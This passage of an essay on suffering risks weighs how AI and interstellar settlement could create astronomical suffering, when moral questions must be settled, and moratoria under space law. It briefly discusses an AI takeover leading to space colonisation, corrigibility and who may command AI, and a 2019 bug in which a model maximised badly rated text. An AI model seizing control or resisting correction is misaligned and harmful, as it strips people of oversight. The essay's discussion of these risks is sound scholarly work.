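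Some people think that no such atrocity is acceptable, however happy everyone else is. Stone compares the question to *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, Ursula Le Guin's story about a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Stone says that a pure utilitarian might accept such suffering, but feels a responsibility to stop such catastrophes from ever happening. On that view, the controller is far better, because it gives a 99% chance of no atrocity instead of almost no chance.

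Taken literally, though, this view treats one tortured star system as just as bad as a billion. A less extreme version would say that more atrocities are worse, but less than proportionally so. Let the badness of n atrocities be n^a, where a is between 0 and 1. At 0, all that matters is whether any atrocity happens, and at 1, every atrocity counts in full. The two arrangements are equally bad when

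1,000^a = 0.01 × (1,000,000,000)^a

which gives a = 1/3. Someone would therefore have to think that a thousand atrocities are less than ten times as bad as one to prefer the controller with these numbers. That is hard to accept for anyone who worries about s-risks because of their scale.

Besides a single controller or a billion isolated settlements, another possibility is that many people share power at home and agree on some limits before anyone leaves. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes how AI could make this less likely by enabling coups, concentrating wealth among the owners of capital, or letting one country dominate the world. With fewer people in power, there would probably be fewer value systems among them and less room for moral trade, in which people with different values bargain to get more of what each cares about most. For example, a few people who hated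 cruelty could pay the rest not to practise it.

Stone's multiplication favours diversity here. Suppose one powerful person in 10,000 cares intensely about using distant resources well. A ruling group of ten would have about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 100,000 would almost certainly include one. In one model in *The value of moral diversity*, the benefits grow with the logarithm of the number of powerful people, but level off between 100,000 and a million. Larger groups are also likely to include rivals who want the same resources for something else. If more than a tenth of powerful people are rivals, a few dedicated altruists add little.

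Moral trade also requires people to communicate and enforce their agreements, so it would be much easier before a launch than afterward, between distant stars. But bargaining can expose compassionate people to extortion, which is another reason to work out, before AI systems become powerful, how they should respond to threats.

### Why Gloor gives AI such a high priority

In a 2018 analysis, Lukas Gloor asks what people with "downside-focused" values should work on. Values are downside-focused if, given the facts, acting on them mainly means preventing bad outcomes. As a rough guide, this includes the values of people who think reducing extreme suffering is 100 to 1,000 times more important than creating the greatest possible happiness.

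Gloor imagines a case where 10% of possible futures are much like today's world and another 10% contain astronomical suffering. Turning all the ordinary futures into paradise would prevent less suffering than making astronomical suffering just one percentage point less likely. Downside-focused people should therefore concentrate on the worst futures, and Gloor thinks advanced AI will strongly influence whether they happen.

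A superintelligent AI with stable goals would probably settle space, whatever those goals were, because extra resources help with almost anything. This makes AI unlike nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Those could set technology back and delay a launch, or even prevent one, but an AI takeover would probably lead to one. AGI and the launch could then be two stages of the same disaster, with nobody able to intervene between them. (Gloor doesn't suggest that downside-focused people should make human extinction more likely, and argues that they should cooperate with those who want humanity to survive.)

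Successful alignment could prevent much of this suffering, since an AI that cared about it would run fewer dangerous simulations and choose kinder designs for its workers. But an AI that is almost aligned might be worse than one with an arbitrary goal. A system that tries to create as many happy minds as possible but misunderstands happiness could fill galaxies with miserable ones. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless precedent from 2019, when OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as possible.

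For this reason, Gloor thinks ordinary alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive from a downside-focused perspective, and strongly positive if researchers take particular care to avoid the worst failures. They could build AI systems that accept correction, and avoid trying to give early systems a complete account of human values. They could also start with a limited AI that keeps the peace and gives everyone more time to think. Gloor also rates AI policy work highly, especially efforts to prevent a race that would make developers rush.

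This ranking fits cruel rulers, digital labour and threats between AI systems better than it fits sending microbes to other planets, which may not require AI. It also depends on how stable an AI's goals are. Gloor considers whether goals might become harder to preserve as systems grow more capable, so that no single AI stays in charge. The resulting competition might create more minds that can suffer, because systems that must model their rivals and react quickly may be especially likely to be sentient.

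Some people argue that ensuring humanity's survival is enough, because wiser descendants can decide what to do about suffering. Gloor replies that this works only if careful, compassionate people are still in control by then, and in that case they would already have avoided most of the worst futures.

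## When the questions about suffering have to be answered

Leaving hard moral questions to wiser descendants works only if they can still act on the answers. Each question therefore has a deadline, after which an answer can no longer change what happens. For some questions the deadline is the arrival of AGI, and for others it is the first interstellar launch. By then, a civilization may need only a provisional rule that prevents the worst outcomes, as long as people can improve it later.

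### Full answers and provisional safeguards

A civilization that wants to settle other stars eventually has to know which minds can suffer and decide how to weigh suffering against happiness. DiGiovanni describes a wide range of views on that tradeoff. Classical utilitarians may accept a small risk of suffering for a great deal of happiness. Others think suffering counts for much more than happiness, and on "lexical" views no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering.

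Suppose a launch would create a million happy lives for every miserable one. Someone who thinks misery matters 1,000 times as much as happiness should favour it, but someone who thinks it matters ten million times as much, or who holds a lexical view, should oppose it. Nobody can judge whether the launch is worthwhile without deciding how much misery matters relative to happiness.

People can agree to forbid torture without settling any of this. DiGiovanni points out that most moral views hold that severe suffering is worth preventing, even though they differ about what is good. A ban on deliberate torture doesn't require a theory of consciousness either, if it is based on intent, for example by forbidding anyone to run a system in order to make it suffer. People would lose almost nothing by following such a ban, even if the systems turned out to be unable to feel.

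An intent-based ban wouldn't help a digital worker whose pain is a side effect of its design. How much this matters depends partly on whether sentient AIs are likely to arise by accident when people build useful ones, a question Futerman (2025) raises in *Gideon Futerman's Quick takes*. Futerman wants more people to work out what government after AGI should look like if most of the beings who matter are digital, instead of only investigating whether such minds could be sentient. That work can start now because it assumes an answer to the sentience question.

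The table gives a deadline for each matter.

| Matter | What it needs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI systems accept changes to their rules | Safeguard | Before AGI |
| Who can command powerful AI systems | Safeguard | Before AGI |
| How AI systems respond to threats | Safeguard | Before AGI |
| Deliberate torture | Ban based on intent | Before AGI |
| Who may leave the solar system | Rule requiring consent | Before anyone can build a settlement craft |
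| Which minds can suffer | Provisional protection, then a full answer | Protection before mass use of digital workers, full answer before launch |
| How to weigh suffering against happiness | Full answer | Before launch |
| Who owns other star systems | Temporary rules, then a full answer | Before launch |

### What has to exist before AGI

The most important safeguard is to keep values revisable. If the AI systems that enforce the law will never accept a new definition of suffering, people have to get the definition right before they switch the systems on.

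MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) distinguishes AI whose goal is to do good from corrigible AI, which lets certain people intervene to stop it from doing harm. Corrigible systems keep values revisable, but they would also obey a cruel ruler who gained the right to correct them, so a second safeguard has to limit who can command them. The essay suggests requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several providers, and having more than one branch of government oversee it.

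MacAskill also sees an advantage in AI that reasons well about morality for itself. Such an AI might correct small flaws in its method of reasoning, whereas an AI given a slightly wrong moral view would tend to keep it. But he doubts that companies will build AI that reasons this way, because they want predictable products, and he accepts that building it may conflict with corrigibility. For suffering risks, corrigibility seems the safer choice at first, as long as the power to correct the AI belongs to an institution with checks on it rather than to one person.

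The ban on torture should be harder to weaken than other rules. A simple majority might be able to extend it to new kinds of minds, while removing a kind of mind could take two votes, ten years apart, each with a three-quarters majority. Wrongly excluding minds that can suffer could cause agony on an enormous scale, whereas protecting minds that feel nothing would cause some inconvenience. This reasoning doesn't extend to political rights. MacAskill warns that giving AIs too many rights too early could increase the risk of losing control of them.

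The way people treat digital minds could also become permanent without a permanent law. MacAskill worries that people will get used to owning AIs and won't want to give up the benefits. He expects companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, which would damage the evidence that later researchers need. If developers have trained a system to deny that it suffers, its denials are not evidence either way. Keeping copies and records of systems from before such training would be cheap.

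Waiting for a full answer would allow suffering even if the answer arrived well before launch. Suppose ten billion digital workers suffer for 50 years while researchers study the question. That is 500 billion years of misery. If settlers had taken the same mistake to 100 billion star systems, with ten billion workers in each, they would cause that much misery every sixtieth of a second. Launch is therefore the deadline that matters most for limiting total suffering, but that doesn't justify ignoring the first ten billion workers.

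### What an early answer is worth

Let a be the probability that the AGI transition fixes a matter, so that any later answer comes too late. If an answer before AGI is worth V, an answer after AGI but before launch is worth (1 − a)V on average. Suppose early work costs C1 and later work costs C2. Early work then gives more value per unit of cost if

C1/C2 < 1/(1 − a)

| Chance that AGI fixes the matter (a) | Early work is better if it costs less than |
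|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 3.3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 100 times |

The value of *a* will differ between questions, though Stone's guess that about 70% of the long-run future is decided on Earth might suggest a value near 0.7. For how AI systems respond to threats, *a* is probably high, since developers settle much of that when they build the systems. It is probably lower for who gets which star.

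AI researchers could easily reduce the resources needed for later work by a factor of 100. Under the rule, waiting would then be better unless a was above 0.99, which seems to support postponing almost everything.

However, the rule assumes that early and later answers are equally good and that people are equally likely to act on them. Suppose a later answer is q times as good, and people act on early answers with probability e and on later ones with probability u. The threshold becomes

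e / ((1 − a) × q × u)

AI help might double the quality of later answers, making q equal to 2. If a is 0.7 and people are 50% likely to act on an answer in either period, this lowers the threshold from 3.3 to about 1.7. But if the people in power after AGI depend on digital labour, they might be only 10% likely to act on an unwelcome answer, which would raise the threshold to about 8.3.

Value per unit of cost can also be the wrong comparison. Suppose an answer is worth 100 before AGI, a is 0.2, and the work costs 10 now or 1 later. Waiting gives an expected 80 for a cost of 1, a much better ratio than 100 for 10. But answering now gains 20 for an extra cost of 9, which is worthwhile unless the money could do more elsewhere. The ratio is the right guide for someone choosing among many similar questions on a fixed budget, but a poor one for a single question on which an enormous amount depends.

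In a discussion of *Which questions can't we punt*, one participant objects to discounting the value of early work because AI may help later. Someone who works on a question early may be aiming at the worlds where AI help doesn't arrive in time. They should then plan explicitly for those worlds and consider how much influence they would have there. People in those worlds may never get the chance to improve on an early answer, so it should be simple and hard to misuse. A short ban on cruelty would probably do better than a subtle theory of consciousness that needs another century of work.

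The rule also treats *a* as fixed, but safeguards can reduce it. Suppose there are ten questions, each worth 100 if people answer it before AGI, and *a* is 0.7 for all of them. Leaving all ten until later has an expected value of 300. A single safeguard with an 80% chance of keeping open every question that AGI would otherwise have fixed would reduce *a* to 0.14 and raise the expected value of waiting to 860. That gain of 560 is eight times the gain of 70 from answering one question early, which is a strong reason to work on revisable AI before trying to finish the theory of which minds can suffer.

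### The long reflection

If the safeguards hold, a civilization could use the time between AGI and launch for a long reflection. An essay from Forethought describes the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", which is any state from which humanity is well placed to reach an excellent future.

Ord has suggested a reflection lasting centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. Stone gives humanity only a 10% to 30% chance of getting through all the hard moral and scientific problems, and expects most of the successes to involve an aligned superintelligence that does the reflection quickly.

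*'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) rejects the proposal. One serious difficulty is that someone would have to stop everyone else from acting until the reflection ends. A government with that much power could become the permanent regime the reflection was meant to prevent. Stone acknowledges that a world government that blocked interstellar travel might be extremely stable and let civilization stagnate. Long debate might also favour the ideas that spread best over those with the best arguments, and a society that has stood still for 10,000 years might be a poor judge of how to live in an expanding one.

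MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes starting much smaller. The country that leads in AI could pause frontier development for a month, then decide each month whether to continue the pause. Or, once aligned human-level AI exists, it could invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution that covers matters such as AI rights and space resources. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and negotiate again. The whole process might take months, or thousands of years if people want to do the thinking themselves.

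Extending a pause in steps means that nobody has to agree to a long delay at the outset, but every extension is another chance for the pause to end. If people extended it one month at a time, they would need 1,022 extensions to reach 85 years. Even with a 99% chance of agreement each time, the pause would have only about a 0.003% chance of lasting that long. If each extension were twice as long as the one before, they would need only nine, and an 80% chance of agreement each time would give the pause about a 13% chance of lasting 85 years.

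Readers of MacAskill's proposal raised two objections. Oscar D thinks people who favour rapid progress might refuse even a short pause once they know its supporters hope to extend it, though he doesn't think supporters should hide this. Jacob Watts questions the comparison with lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each period of security to prepare a longer one. He argues that rulers want to keep power throughout, whereas people who deliberate may change their minds about whether to continue. He adds that a constitution which lasts for a month, then a year, then longer could itself gradually lead to lock-in.

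Both objections seem right, and the second suggests that a temporary constitution should not settle who owns the stars or what status digital minds have, though it could extend the time for thinking. If it settled those questions for longer and longer periods, people would come to depend on the arrangements before anyone had finished thinking about them.

### Commitments that expire

In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living generation. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for a definitive version started after five years, and the new agreements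 came into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks this approach especially suits AI rights and space resources, because nobody yet knows what the right decisions would be.

Calendar time may be a bad way to limit how long laws last after AGI. For digital minds that think 1,000 times faster than humans, a 20-year law would last 20,000 subjective years. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. But 20 subjective years would pass for these minds in about a week, and human voters could hardly keep up.

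Expiry dates also reopen a bargain when one side may have become much stronger. Suppose two powers sign a treaty as equals, and one then doubles its industry every year while the other takes two years to double. After 20 years, the first power's industry is about 1,000 times larger. It has no reason to renew equal terms, and the weaker side can foresee this when it signs.

If permission to mine an asteroid lapses, the miners have to stop, but if a ban on launches lapses, somebody may leave, and nobody can undo that. A ban that needs renewal every 20 years must survive 49 votes to last 1,000 years. If each vote has a 99% chance of passing, the ban has about a 61% chance of lasting that long. If each has a 95% chance, the ban's chance falls to about 8%. Permissions should therefore expire by default, while prohibitions on irreversible acts should continue until people vote to change them. This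 makes the ban harder to lose by accident, but it also favors anyone who wants to keep it forever.

### What the law now requires of an interstellar launch

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no special rules for travel to other stars. It lets all states explore and use space freely, but they can't claim territory there. Each state is responsible for what its companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise them. States are also liable for certain kinds of damage, and must avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. If a state expects a mission to interfere harmfully with another's activities in space, it must consult them first. None of these rules gives other countries a veto, or requires anyone to show that a settlement won't cause mass suffering.

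The duty of continual supervision might be the most useful rule for someone who wanted to stop a launch. A government that must wait almost nine years for a reply from Alpha Centauri can't supervise a settlement there in any ordinary sense, so it arguably shouldn't authorise one. But this reading of the treaty is untested, and the drafters were thinking about satellites and the Moon. A state can also withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice.

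In the United States, a private company needs a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, which can also review what the rocket carries. The grounds for refusal include public safety, national security, foreign policy and international obligations. The welfare of minds at the destination isn't one of them, although a government that wanted to stop a mission could probably cite foreign policy. The law defines a launch as a departure from Earth, so a craft that robots build from asteroid metal and send off from an orbit near the Sun might not need a licence.

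The essay for Forethought calls the American attitude to private extraction of space resources very permissive, and notes that it is unclear which private uses would violate the treaty. MacAskill proposes adding a small clause to future laws and treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for missions that inspectors have verified to be scientific. He thinks an advocate could get such a clause adopted without much resistance, since hardly anyone in space policy expects rapid expansion in the next 10 to 30 years.

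That seems worth doing now, while there is little interest in settlement. Once settlement looks profitable, accepting the same clause could mean giving up a galaxy. But an exemption for science would be hard to enforce. For example, someone could easily hide Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator inside a research craft.

### The price of a moratorium

A moratorium could be a complete ban, a requirement for many countries to approve each mission, or a strong norm. MacAskill suggests that limits on the use of space could take effect only when some condition is met, such as the start of an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself) or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. A moratorium like this would be easier to accept now because it would restrict nobody until then.

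A threshold of 1% might not give much warning. If Earth's economy stayed the same size, a space economy that doubled every year would catch up in a little under seven years, and one that doubled every month would catch up in under seven months. By that point, the companies and countries subject to the ban might be strong enough to ignore it. The inspectors and the means of enforcement would have to exist before the condition was met.

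If we waited 1,000 years to launch, we would lose only about one part in five million of the reachable universe. A more important drawback is that everyone would still live around one star. Suppose settlements elsewhere would have saved civilization from a 0.01% chance of extinction per century. A 1,000-year delay would then reduce the future's expected value by about 0.1%, which is 5,000 times the loss from unreachable territory. Yet if the delay reduced the chance of a disastrous launch from 5% to 4%, the benefit would be ten times as large as that 0.1% loss for someone who thinks such a launch would be as bad as extinction. People who give special weight to suffering should accept a longer delay.

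The power needed for enforcement could be the largest drawback. If 1,000 groups are able to launch, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of doing so despite enforcement, one will succeed about every ten years. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all for a century, an authority would have to reduce each group's yearly chance to about one in a million. That would probably require inspectors in every large shipyard and on every large launcher, with the right to examine any AI on board.

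Monitoring energy use would be less intrusive, but it would work only for a while. Launching even one of Armstrong and Sandberg's smallest probes takes as much energy as humanity now uses in 14 hours, which a group would struggle to hide today. A Dyson swarm at 0.1% of its full size would produce that much energy in about eight microseconds.

An authority that could enforce a moratorium under those conditions would be close to a dominant institution, and would have the means to make its own values permanent. Postponing the launch could then make lock-in inside the solar system more likely. Dividing the power among several blocs, each with its own inspectors and a veto over any launch, could reduce this danger. No single ruler could then send prisons to other stars, but any bloc could also block a rescue mission, or demand something terrible in exchange for its consent.

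MacAskill thinks the world probably won't choose to delay widespread use of space resources. In that case, people would have to work instead on the terms for owning other star systems, including whether owners may create beings that suffer egregiously, which is one of the questions he lists. A rule against creating such beings would need enforcers aboard the first craft.
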